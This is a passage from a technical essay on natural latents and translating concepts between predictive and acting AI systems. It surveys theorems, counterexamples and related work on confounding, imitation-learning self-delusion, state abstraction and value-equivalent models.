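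Discussion of the proof exposed one real limitation: the theorem bounds only the *sum* of the errors. For example, the original bent coin's flips share 0.320 bits. A latent that equals the first flip one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of 0.317 bits and redundancy errors totaling 0.007 bits. A deterministic latent that mediates at least this well can't be constant, and every non-constant one has redundancy errors of at least 0.680 bits, about a hundred times as large. The bound on the sum still holds because a constant latent has a total error of 0.320 bits, slightly less than the stochastic latent's 0.324.

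The size of C is a bigger problem in practice. The stochastic errors of Carol's bias total one bit, so the theorem guarantees her a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. Her two batches share only 3.9 bits of information, so even a latent with a single fixed value does far better than that. Longer batches hardly help, since the stochastic total stays at one bit while the shared information grows very slowly. Yet her best choice of intervals had a total error of only a little over one bit. The new theorem settles the question in principle, but C has to fall to something like 2 to 5, where Lorell expects it to end up, before the bound is useful in cases like hers.

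### Predictors that nearly agree

Two separately trained networks will hardly ever agree exactly on observables. Wentworth and Lorell's error terms don't cover imperfect agreement, and Wentworth acknowledged in discussion that the theorems aren't always robust to it.

A failure isn't hard to construct. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two copies of a random 1,000-bit file. Alice gives a one-in-a-million chance that the second copy is unrelated to the first, and Bob gives one in a hundred. Their forecasts are close, with a KL divergence of 0.014 bits in one direction and 0.12 bits in the other. Alice's latent is the first copy, which mediates exactly and has a redundancy error of 0.001 bits. Bob's latent records the file's contents if the copies match and only "unrelated" if they don't, and it also mediates exactly in his model.

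If Alice and Bob agreed perfectly, the theorem would limit the uncertainty about her latent, given his, to 0.001 bits. Under Bob's probabilities, that uncertainty is 10 bits, because one time in a hundred his latent reveals nothing about a 1,000-bit file. How much harm this does depends on whose probabilities are right. If the copies differ only one time in a million, Bob's latent nearly always contains the file.

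A reader of the theorem argued that a robust version would be valuable. It would imply that even a predictor much more capable than people needs concepts that translate into human ones in any domain where it doesn't predict much better than people do. Wentworth agreed that this would follow, but only if the theorems held under approximate agreement.

His suggested way round the problem replaces probabilities with computer programs. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data and favours the short ones. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* imagines two of them, a customer and a bartender, who have to agree on what counts as "one of those" when the customer points at a drink. The observables are now particular strings of data, one for each drink in the bar. A latent is a shared string that a computer combines with a separate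 string for each drink to print out that drink's data. The two conditions become:

- **Mediation:** the shared string and all the separate strings together are close to the shortest possible description of all the drinks.
- **Redundancy:** for each drink, the shared string and that drink's own string are close to the shortest possible description of that drink alone.

A mediating string must contain everything relevant to more than one drink, because writing it twice would waste space. A redundant string can contain only what all the drinks have in common, because anything else would make the description of some drink too long. So a short program can compute any redundant string from any mediating one.

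This version doesn't involve forecasts, so the predictors can't disagree about them. In the file example, if the two copies match, any near-shortest description of the pair stores the contents once, so Alice and Bob both have them. However, both predictors must see exactly the same data, as another reader objected, and the proof assumes that they use the same computer. They must also compress the data almost perfectly, although no program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data. Real networks may come close to agreeing on their forecasts, but there is no reason to think they come close to perfect compression, so this version looks less applicable to them.

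There are also theorems about neural networks in particular. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study networks that turn an input x into a vector f(x), give each possible output y a vector g(y), and predict

P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Language models such as GPT-2 and ordinary image classifiers belong to this family. Earlier researchers had shown that if two such networks give identical probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then f(x) in one is an invertible linear transformation of f(x) in the other. This is stronger than Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion, because the translation is just multiplication by a matrix. But Nielsen and colleagues prove that the result does not hold under approximate agreement, because two networks can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while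 their vectors remain far from any linear relationship.

Their construction rearranges the output vectors, and a case with four labels in two dimensions is enough to see it:

| Direction | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Cat | Cat |
| Right | Dog | Lorry |
| Down | Lorry | Dog |
| Left | Car | Car |

Suppose each network turns a picture into a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the correct label's vector, and the label vectors have length 10. Both networks then give the correct label a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is less than 0.001 bits. A straight line separates the animals from the vehicles in the first network, but no straight line does so in the second, because cat and dog point in opposite directions, as do lorry and car. An engineer who found an "animal" direction in the first network would not find one in the second.

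The two networks disagree only about very unlikely labels. For a picture of a cat, the first makes "dog" about 22,000 times as probable as "lorry", and the second does the reverse. This difference barely affects the KL divergence because all these probabilities are tiny. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that is more sensitive to it, based on the variation in the logarithms of the probabilities. If two networks are within ε by this measure, the dissimilarity of their vectors is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions.

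The problem also arises with real data. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found some that performed about equally well with substantially different representations. Neither these results nor the constructed cases contradict the translation theorem. In the four-label example, each network's vector still determines the label, so a translation exists, but it is nonlinear. Engineers often look for concepts as directions in a network, so they could miss a concept even when the network contains all the information needed to recover it.

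### Dividing the same data in different ways

Two predictors that agree perfectly may still divide their observations differently. Suppose a sensor in each of two rooms sends one report in the morning and one in the afternoon. Each report records whether the sun is out, which is the same for both rooms but can change during the day, and whether that room's radiator works, which doesn't change. The morning weather, the afternoon weather and the states of the two radiators are all independent of one another.

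Alice divides the reports by room. Her two parts share only the weather, so the morning and afternoon weather together form an exact natural latent. Bob divides the same reports by time of day. His two parts share only the condition of the radiators, so that condition is also an exact natural latent. The two latents have no information in common, even though Alice and Bob agree on every forecast.

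Divisions are usually based on separation in space or time, but that doesn't settle this case, because Alice uses space and Bob uses time. It seems sensible to conclude that both latents are real and that a good predictor of all four reports would represent both. But a rich environment has an enormous number of such latents, and most of them don't matter to anyone.

In discussion, Wentworth and Lorell's answer is to favour latents that are natural over more of the world. Features that all cats share recur wherever there are cats, while the details of one cat's genome recur only in that cat's cells. The shared features are therefore more likely to matter to a given agent, unless it expects to spend a lot of time near that cat. This is a reasonable default, but it makes the choice of latent depend partly on the agent's situation.

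*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* suggests a more formal criterion, which is to sort the drinks into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and different groups are independent. At most one sorting can satisfy this, because two drinks must go in the same group exactly when they share information. The customer and the bartender would then arrive at the same categories without discussing them.

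However, the criterion only sorts things that someone has already separated. The post assumes that both inductors see the bar as a collection of individual drinks, and calls this its most egregious simplification. The independence condition is also hard to meet, because most things in the world are at least slightly correlated. The proposed remedy is to ignore correlations explained by shared background knowledge, which works only if the two inductors have the same background knowledge.

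### When the concepts change

Learning can also alter the concepts themselves. When chemists discovered that water is H₂O, they changed their predictions for some experiments on it. Their models from before and after the discovery therefore disagree about some observables, even though both seem to include the same concept of water.

The theorem covers part of this case, because it requires agreement only about X₁ and X₂. If both models make the same predictions about how two glasses of water will pour and freeze, a natural latent over those observations carries over from the old model to the new one. Wentworth and Lorell propose that scientists could use this to make their concepts compatible with future theories. But the theorem can't relate the models where their predictions differ, and those differences are what the chemists learned.

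Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is a rival account of where concepts come from. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it and natural latents as approaches to the same question. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, explains it through an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it is relevant to. Visitors can ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible.

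In the office building, the questions could be about the readings in rooms 12, 13 and 14. A weather notebook would have all three tags. An open window that affects only rooms 12 and 13 would get a notebook with those two tags. Each room would also have a notebook for its own peculiarities. Writing the weather into every room's notebook would be wasteful whenever somebody asked about two rooms together.

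In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents, and entropy measures their length. The score for a set of questions is the total entropy of the latents a clerk must fetch, counting only what each adds to the more widely shared ones. The score can never be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. A **perfect condensation** achieves this minimum for every set of questions.

This requirement goes beyond making good predictions. A model that generates each reading from all the previous ones can predict perfectly, and it gets a perfect score if asked for every reading. It does badly if asked for only the last reading, because that reading depends on all the earlier ones.

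If Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same variables, each of Alice's latents is a function of those of Bob's latents whose tags include all of its tags. For example, Bob's window and weather latents together would determine Alice's window latent. A single natural latent is a special case, in which one latent has every tag and the others have one tag each. Condensation can thus describe a window and the weather as two concepts, whereas the natural latent between rooms 12 and 13 would combine them. It can also separate the ratio of donut sizes, which all three boxes share, from the ratio of flavours, which only two share.

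Perfect condensations don't always exist, even approximately. Suppose a third sensor is on exactly when two independent random sensors differ. Any two of the three are independent, so no notebook could usefully have two tags, and each sensor needs its own. The three notebooks contain three bits in total, but the sensors' readings contain only two, because any two readings determine the third. *Condensation* also raises doubts about the theory as a model of thinking, because the theory ignores the cost of computation and relies on a rather artificial rule about which notebooks to fetch.

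Condensation also faces the problem of how to divide the world. According to *Condensation*, Eisenstat avoids calling the starting variables "observations" because splitting observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. He considers natural latents too objective and wants a theory of what different minds have in common, without a universally correct description of the world. The review notes that his mathematics doesn't yet reflect this. Given the starting variables, the theorem still picks out one correct set of latents, up to translation. It allows latents that nobody could define in terms of the starting variables, so it can accommodate a discovery like H₂O. But it compares two sets of latents for the same variables, so it doesn't cover a discovery that changes the predictions.

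Chan, Lang and Jenner argued in their 2023 review of Wentworth's work on the broader natural abstraction hypothesis that the theorems published by then did not prove its main claims. They asked for more precise definitions and more experiments. The translation theorem now provides a precise statement about convergence, but it doesn't show that natural latents are common in the world or that trained systems find them.

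A more philosophical objection is that convergence is always relative to a scale and an observer. Even temperature, the standard example, depends on deciding which differences between molecular states to ignore, and another observer could decide differently. Theories of different scales in physics don't always fit together smoothly, so adding data from more scales might produce a patchwork of concepts instead of one shared set. All of that data would also come from human instruments that people pointed at things they found interesting.

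Wentworth responds that the chaotic motion that makes temperature a natural latent would limit a superintelligence or an alien just as much as a person. This is persuasive when observers measure large chunks of gas. But ten molecules determine the temperature only to within about a quarter of its value, so for an observer who divides the gas into chunks of ten molecules, temperature isn't redundant and therefore isn't a natural latent.

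The objection therefore applies more strongly to a claim about all possible minds than to a comparison of the forecasting and heating networks, which observe the building at the same scale.

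## From two predictors to a predictor and an agent

The translation theorem compares two systems that both make forecasts. Someone who wanted to apply it to the forecasting and heating networks in the office building would have to argue like this:

1. The predictor has a natural latent Λ over two sets of observables, X₁ and X₂.
2. The agent's internal state M mediates between X₁ and X₂.
3. The predictor and the agent assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.

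Therefore, the agent's state determines the predictor's latent.

The argument is valid because it is the theorem with M in place of Bob's latent. The same error bound applies, so the uncertainty about Λ given M is at most the mediation error of M plus the two redundancy errors of Λ.

Researchers can check the first premise by examining the predictor alone. The other two concern the agent, and neither obviously holds. A network that controls heating is not trained to explain what two rooms have in common, and a policy may not assign probabilities to anything.

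### Does the agent's state mediate?

For a predictor, the second premise follows from good forecasting. Suppose a network reads X₁, computes an internal state M from it, and forecasts X₂ from M alone. We can score each forecast by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. On average, the best forecast from M has a log loss of H(X₂ | M), and the best forecast from X₁ has a log loss of H(X₂ | X₁). The difference is exactly the mediation error:

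H(X₂ | M) − H(X₂ | X₁) = I(X₁; X₂ | M)

A network whose forecasts come within 0.1 bits of the best possible therefore has a mediation error of at most 0.1 bits. Training a predictor reduces this error directly, even if the training wasn't designed to find natural latents.

Rewards don't guarantee this. Let W, N₁ and N₂ be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let X₁ = (W, N₁) and X₂ = (W, N₂). In the building, W might be whether it is freezing outside, and N₁ and N₂ whether the radiators in rooms 12 and 13 work. W is an exact natural latent because either pair determines it and the two pairs are independent given W.

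Suppose an agent sees X₁ and earns a reward only for naming N₁. It can store N₁ and discard W. Given N₁, the two pairs still share W, so the mediation error is 1 bit. The theorem then allows up to 1 bit of uncertainty about W, which is the most W can have. The agent's state leaves that full bit, so the agent can get a perfect score without keeping any of the predictor's concept.

If the agent is instead rewarded for guessing the W in X₂ after seeing X₁, it must keep W to get a perfect score. The table adds two cases, one in which the agent is right only 90% of the time and one in which it sees both pairs before it acts.

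| What earns the reward | What the agent stores | Mediation error (bits) | Uncertainty about W (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming N₁ | N₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Guessing the W in X₂ | W | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with 90% accuracy enough | A copy of W that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Naming W and saying whether N₁ and N₂ match | W, and whether N₁ and N₂ match | 1 | 0 |

The contrast is sharper when a bottleneck limits how much information a system can pass from its inputs to its outputs. If M has room for only one bit, a network must store W to forecast X₂ perfectly, while an agent must discard W to name N₁ perfectly. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with a bottleneck will often represent natural latents if they need to predict some observables from others, but they offer this as an intuition without a proof. In other tasks, the same bottleneck can keep a system from representing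 the latent.

For any exact natural latent Λ, the two error columns agree whenever the agent computes its state M from X₁ alone. Λ accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share, so whatever they still share given M is the part of Λ that M leaves out, and I(X₁; X₂ | M) = H(Λ | M). Assuming that M mediates between X₁ and X₂ is therefore the same as assuming that M contains Λ, so the second premise needs evidence of its own. One could test it by training a small forecaster to predict X₂ from M and comparing its log loss with that of a forecaster that sees X₁.

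The premise can also fail without the agent losing the concept, as it does for the agent that compares N₁ with N₂. Knowing whether the two bits match lets you work out N₂ from N₁, so the agent's state creates a new link between X₁ and X₂. The mediation error is then 1 bit, even though the state still contains all of W. Heating networks probably make such comparisons often, because balancing two rooms means comparing them. A large mediation error is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that the concept is missing.

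Even when the premise holds, the concept can be as hard to find as it is in Bob's model when he memorises X₁. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose stricter criteria, under which a network's internal state contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps that state to a simplified description of the world. Good predictions aren't enough, since a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe without containing anything worth calling a model of the game. For the network to have *learned* the model, there must also be no equally simple function that recovers the description from the input. An agent that copied X₁ into memory would fail this test, because W is already one of the two entries in its input.

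Li and colleagues study only how a network represents the state of the world and leave the effects of actions for later work. Those effects make the third premise difficult.

### Which probabilities?

Instead of asking what probabilities a policy assigns, an engineer can record the sensor readings together with the heating network's internal activity. These records have a joint distribution over X₁, X₂ and M even if the network represents no probabilities, and the error bound applies to that distribution. The third premise then requires only that the predictor's probabilities match the frequencies in the records.

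But the frequencies depend on who runs the heating. In an unheated building, frost cools every room, so the weather is something like a natural latent between the readings in two rooms. If a heating network with an outdoor sensor offsets the frost perfectly and keeps both rooms at exactly 20°C, the readings never change, so they share no information and the only natural latent between them is a constant. Predicting these readings then requires no information about the weather, although the network needs that information to keep the rooms at 20°C. If we also count the valve positions as observables, the weather is again something like a natural latent, because the valves in both rooms open wider on freezing days.

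So a predictor can lack a concept that the agent has because the agent performs well. Before comparing their concepts, we have to specify what the predictor predicts. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three prediction problems that people tend to conflate. Two concern a channel, which is a rule that gives the probabilities of outputs for each sequence of inputs.

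| Prediction problem | What the model predicts | When two histories belong to the same predictive state |
|---|---|---|
| Environment channel | Future observations, given any future actions | Every sequence of actions leads to the same probabilities of observations |
| Agent channel | Future actions, given any future observations | Every sequence of observations leads to the same probabilities of actions |
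| Joint process | The actions and observations that this agent and this environment will produce together | Every future sequence of actions and observations has the same probability |

For the environment channel, for example, two histories h and h′ belong to the same predictive state if

P(future observations | future actions, h) = P(future observations | future actions, h′)

for every choice of future actions. A predictive state is thus a class of histories that give the same forecast for one stated problem. It keeps everything in the past that helps with that problem and nothing more, so any other summary of the past that forecasts equally well must determine it. In the joint process, the state mediates exactly between past and future. It need not be a natural latent, though, because the future may not reveal which state the process was in.

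### An environment with infinitely many states and a process with five

The three sets of states can differ greatly, even in tiny systems. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, an environment contains one hidden bit, and an agent has two actions. *Reset* sets the bit by a fair coin flip, and *hold* leaves it unchanged. After each action, a sensor gives a noisy reading of the bit. Suppose the reading is wrong 10% of the time.

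The agent is a controller that resets, then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds again before resetting. If the reading is 0, it resets immediately.

A model of the environment channel has to allow for any sequence of actions, including arbitrarily long runs of holds. During such a run, the readings behave like flips of the bent coin from earlier, and each one adds evidence about the hidden bit. After one, two and three readings of 1 in a row, the probability that the bit is 1 is 90%, 98.8% and 99.9%. The chance that another hold reads 1 is then 82%, 89.0% and 89.9%, so these are different predictive states. Each further 1 in the run produces another new state, so the environment has infinitely many.

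The agent channel has only three states, one for each mode of the controller: about to reset, about to hold for the first time, and about to hold for the second time. The joint process has five states.

| What the controller is about to do | Readings since the reset | Probability that the hidden bit is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 50% |
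| Hold for the first time | 1 | 90% | 82% |
| Hold for the first time | 0 | 10% | 18% |
| Hold for the second time | 1, 1 | 98.8% | 89% |
| Hold for the second time | 0, 1 | 50% | 50% |

The controller never holds more than twice in a row, so longer runs of evidence never matter. Evidence also doesn't matter when the controller is about to reset, because the reset erases the hidden bit. A predictor of the joint process can therefore put all histories that end just before a reset in one state. But if someone intervened at that moment and made the controller hold, the probability that the next reading is 1 would be 11% after readings of 0 and 0, and 90% after readings of 1, 1 and 1. Only the environment model distinguishes these histories.

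Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model restricted to the actions that the agent might take. If this model receives an unsupported action, one that the agent would never take after the history so far, it moves to an extra state called a sink and outputs an error symbol from then on. In the example, the restricted model has six states, the five in the table plus the sink.

They prove that this relationship is general. Each ordinary state of the restricted environment model is a function of the joint state, and the joint model also fixes the probabilities of moving between states. The reason is that, for a joint state s,

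P(observation | action, s) = P(action and observation | s) / P(action | s)

Two histories with the same joint forecasts have the same numerator and denominator, so they give the same predictions about the environment. The formula is undefined when the denominator is zero, which is why unsupported actions need the sink. A matching result holds for the agent channel restricted to the observations that can occur.

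This is useful for someone with a predictor trained on records of an agent at work. If the predictor's forecasts are optimal, its state determines every distinction in the environment that affects what happens along the paths the agent takes. The theorem doesn't cover other paths, and it doesn't let us recover the unrestricted models from each other. The environment's state and the agent's state together determine the joint state only under the extra assumption that the pair predicts the joint process as well as the whole history does. The number of joint states is then at most the number of environment states times the number of agent states, but that product is infinite here, so the bound is useless.

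More importantly, the argument about concepts needs the *agent's* state to determine the predictor's, but the theorem goes in the other direction. In the example, the joint state determines the controller's mode, but not the reverse. The mode leaves one bit of uncertainty about the joint state just before the controller's first hold, and 0.680 bits before its second. The controller doesn't need the missing information, because it will do the same thing either way.

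### Predicting from records of behaviour

Predictors usually learn from logs of what some person or machine did, and that causes a further problem. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, contrasts two quantities. The first is P(Y | H, A), the probability of an outcome Y in the logs, given the history H and the action A. The second is P(Y | H, do(A)), where "do" means that somebody sets the action from outside, whatever the usual operator would have chosen. The two are equal under three conditions:

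- **Consistency:** when the logs show an action, the outcome is the one that setting the action would have produced.
- **Exchangeability:** given the recorded history, the choice of action carries no further information about what each action would lead to.
- **Positivity:** the logs give every relevant action a positive probability.

Suppose half of all days are freezing. A caretaker with an outdoor thermometer opens a valve on 90% of freezing days and 10% of mild ones. On freezing days, the room is comfortable 60% of the time with the valve open and 20% with it shut. On mild days, the figures are 100% and 90%. Opening the valve therefore helps in both kinds of weather, but in logs that omit the weather, it appears to make the room comfortable less often.

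| Valve | Comfortable, in the caretaker's logs | Comfortable, if somebody sets the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 64% | 80% |
| Shut | 83% | 55% |

The logged figures are correct as forecasts. If you see that the caretaker has opened the valve, you should expect a colder room, because an open valve is evidence of cold weather. The weather is a confounder, a hidden variable that affects both the action and the outcome. A predictor trained on these logs could easily end up with an internal variable for "valve open" that mostly stands for frost. An engineer who used the predictor's variable as a guide to the heating network's variable for the valve would wrongly conclude that heating cools the room.

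The weather could cause this problem even if the logs recorded it. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, show that a model of only part of the observations can be confounded by the parts it leaves out. This is a problem for small predictors with few sensors, because leaving out a sensor that the agent uses can change what the remaining variables represent.

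Yu proves that missing actions and confounding are separate problems. Two environments can produce identical logs but differ in the effect of an action that nobody took. They can also differ in the effects of common actions, if something outside the recorded history influenced both the choice of action and the result. Collecting more logs of the same kind does not solve either problem.

Rare actions cause prediction errors in practice even without confounding. In a simulated task called Push-T, the agent has to push a block into a target position, so experts who are far from the block nearly always move towards it. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, trained models on expert runs and tested them on Avoid-T, in which the agent moves around the same space but has to stay away from the block. The individual positions and movements in Avoid-T were familiar, but their combinations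 were unusual, and the models failed. Although the models received the action as an input, changing it affected their forecasts too little where the experts had behaved predictably.

Nam and colleagues explain this with a formula. If π is the expert's policy, a model can fit the expert's records by predicting

P(next | now) = Σ P(next | now, action) π(action | now)

which is an average over what the expert would do and no longer depends on the action in question. If the expert always does the same thing in some situation, this average fits the data perfectly. The researchers tested eight variants of four common tasks and found failures in several families of models. Models that received the true positions of objects instead of images also got worse, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation.

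These models were supposed to learn the environment channel, but in places they learned something closer to the joint process. It was easy to assume they had learned the channel because they took actions as an input.

### When a predictor starts to act

Confounding has a stranger effect when somebody uses the predictor itself to choose actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

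The model is a perfect forecaster of the expert. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened a box, it predicts the prize with certainty. If the model instead picks a box by sampling from its own forecast, it has only a one-half chance of finding the prize. Yet it still predicts the prize with certainty, because in its data an open box always meant a prize. The model uses P(prize | box 1) = 1, but the correct probability is P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence of the prize's location, which only the expert could have known.

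The delusion can persist even after the model observes the results of its actions. Another example in the same paper has five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model has no observations yet, picks machine 3 and loses. We can use Bayes' rule to work out the probability it should now assign to machine 3 being the best.

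| | Own action counts as evidence | Own action set by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing machine 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After losing on machine 3 | 33% | 8% |

In the first column, the model's confidence in machine 3 is higher after a loss than before it played. This makes the model more likely to play machine 3 again, and it then counts that choice as more evidence for the machine. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model's own actions counted as evidence, two of the runs got stuck mostly on a wrong machine. When they counted as interventions, all three runs came to favour the best one. The calculation shows why the model can get stuck, but six runs are too few to show how often it does.

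The correction is to leave the probability of the model's own action out of Bayes' rule. If θ is the best machine, a is the action and o is the result, then

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

whereas ordinary conditioning would also multiply by P(a | θ). To make this correction, the system has to know which entries in the history are its own actions, and it needs a model of how the hidden variable influenced the expert. A plain sequence predictor may have neither. The problem disappears if the observations already reveal the hidden variable, because the action then adds no further evidence about it.

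The hidden variable can also be the policy itself. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so two thirds of winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners will therefore usually start with a heart. If it started with a diamond, it would win every time, because it would go on to imitate the winners who started with a diamond, and they all chose diamonds on the later moves.

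A predictor trained on the records of many players can predict later moves better if it represents what kind of player made the earlier ones. An agent with a single fixed policy doesn't need to represent this. A search for a counterpart to the predictor's player-type latent might therefore find nothing in the agent, even if the two systems represent the game itself in the same way.

### Data from interventions

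The simplest fix is to collect data in which the actions are random. If somebody sets the valve by a coin flip each morning, its position is no longer correlated with the weather, and both positions occur on both kinds of day. An ordinary predictor trained on this data will learn the right figures, 80% with the valve open and 55% with it shut. Similarly, somebody who opens one of the two boxes at random finds a prize half the time, and a model trained on such records will predict one half.

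Sometimes very little of this data is enough. Yu constructs a family of two-action environments in which any learner restricted to logs must do worse than the best policy in at least one environment. A single informative intervention lets a learner match the best policy in all of them. As a rough analogy, years of records won't show what a switch on a control panel does if nobody has touched it, but pressing it once might.

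Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching for cases where an expert is available. The model chooses an action, the environment responds, and the expert reveals what they would have done. Training then penalises the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording shows the consequences of the recorded action rather than the model's. Switching to a recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, even if the recordings include every possible sequence, because the prize may have been in a different place in that recording.

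An agent can also supply the data by acting. Douglas and colleagues prove, for idealised models, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates the delusions. The model never had the expert's private information, so its actions don't carry that information. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) reports a related benefit of online data for DreamerV3, a system that trains its policy entirely on futures that its world model generates. If the world model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the policy tends to lead the agent there, and the new data corrects the mistake. A world model trained on another agent's records doesn't get this correction. But online data corrects the world model only in the places the agent visits, so it still leaves gaps.

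When nobody can experiment, extra assumptions may help. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) consider logs that omit the context behind the actions. They recover the expected rewards from proxy variables, which are recorded quantities that carry information about the missing context. The proxies must meet certain mathematical conditions. In the building, the fuel use of the house next door might serve as a proxy for the weather. This avoids setting valves at random, but it works only if the engineer has guessed correctly what was missing.

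Interventional data also makes the third premise more manageable, because a predictor that has learned the effects of every action can be combined with any policy:

P(action and observation | history) = π(action | history) × P(observation | history, do(action))

If the history includes everything the policy uses, this gives the joint process for that agent. Engineers could therefore train one predictor with varied valve settings, plug in the heating network's policy, and look for natural latents in the resulting process. If they later retrained the heating network, they could plug in the new policy without collecting new logs. They couldn't do this with a predictor trained only on the old network's logs, because the new network might open valves that the old one always kept shut.

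## How an agent's goals decide what it keeps

Engineers can get the right probabilities for a building by varying the valve settings, but the heating network's internal state may still leave out the predictor's latent. The agent rewarded only for naming N₁ lost no reward by discarding W, but a different reward would have made W worth keeping. So we need to know which distinctions a goal requires, and whether a wide enough variety of goals requires the same distinctions that a predictor makes.

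### Merging states

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has a standard way to pose this question. A decision problem consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. A **state abstraction** sorts the states into groups, and the agent then acts on the group alone. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, defined five criteria for merging states, and three of them are enough to show the pattern:

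- The states have the same model. Each action earns the same expected reward in all of them and has the same probability of leading to each group.
- The states have the same optimal values. Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and it must match for every action.
- The states have the same optimal action.

Suppose a heating controller finds a room in one of four states. Leaving the valve shut gives zero reward and ends the task. The table shows what happens if the controller opens the valve.

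| State of the room | Immediate reward | What happens next | Q* for opening the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, with an open window | 2 | The task ends | 2 |
| Cold, with a north wall | 2 | The task ends | 2 |
| Cold, with a slow radiator | 1 | The room becomes merely cool | 2 |
| Merely cool | 1 | The task ends | 1 |

The first criterion merges only the open window and the north wall, which leaves three groups. The second also adds the slow radiator to that group, because its reward of 1 now and 1 later adds up to 2. The third puts all four states in one group, because opening the valve is always best. In any decision problem, each criterion merges at least as much as the one before it, because states with the same model have the same optimal values, and states with the same optimal values have the same optimal action.

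Even the strictest criterion does not distinguish an open window from a north wall in this example. A network that forecasts thermometer readings would need to distinguish them if, for example, an open window made the readings fluctuate more. The criterion covers only rewards and movements between groups, so it can discard anything that affects only the sensors.

The loosest criterion works for carrying out a policy but not always for finding one. For example, a fifth state could let the controller choose between serving the room with the open window and serving the merely cool room, with a bonus of 0.1 for the cool one. Serving the room with the open window is the better choice, worth 2 against 1.1. But a controller that has merged the two rooms can distinguish the choices only by the bonus, so it picks the cool room. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between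 MDPs* that planning with merged states gives an optimal policy under four of the five criteria, and can fail only under the loosest, which preserves only the optimal action.

They also give a small grid world whose state has four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. An agent needs the colour and both coordinates to preserve the optimal values. It needs only the two coordinates to preserve the best action and that action's value, and only one coordinate to preserve just the best action. None of these three abstractions keeps the counter, although predicting the whole state would require it.

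Exact criteria rarely merge any states in a rich environment, because no two situations are quite alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies abstractions that merge nearly identical states, and shows that the agent's loss of reward stays within a bound. An agent that tolerates a small loss can drop more of what a predictor would keep than exact criteria allow.

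### Models that only have to get values right

Some agents plan with an explicit model of what their actions do. It would be natural to expect such a model to resemble a predictor's, but an agent can plan perfectly well with a model that makes false predictions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain when. Planning algorithms repeatedly apply an update to a value function v, which assigns a number to each state:

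T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Here the policy π picks the action a, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight. Two models are **value equivalent** for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every combination of a policy and a value function from those sets.

Suppose an action leads to one of four states with equal probability, and the agent's value function assigns them 0, 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 1.5. A model in which the action always leads to the second or third state, with equal probability, gives the same average, so it is just as good for planning with that value function. But it predicts the outcome poorly, because it gives zero probability to the first and fourth states, which together occur half the time.

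Adding goals removes this freedom. If a second value function assigns 1 to the first state and 0 to the others, the model must give the first state its true probability of one quarter. If a third does the same for the second state, only the true model satisfies all three. Grimm and colleagues prove in general that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of value-equivalent models until only the true model remains.

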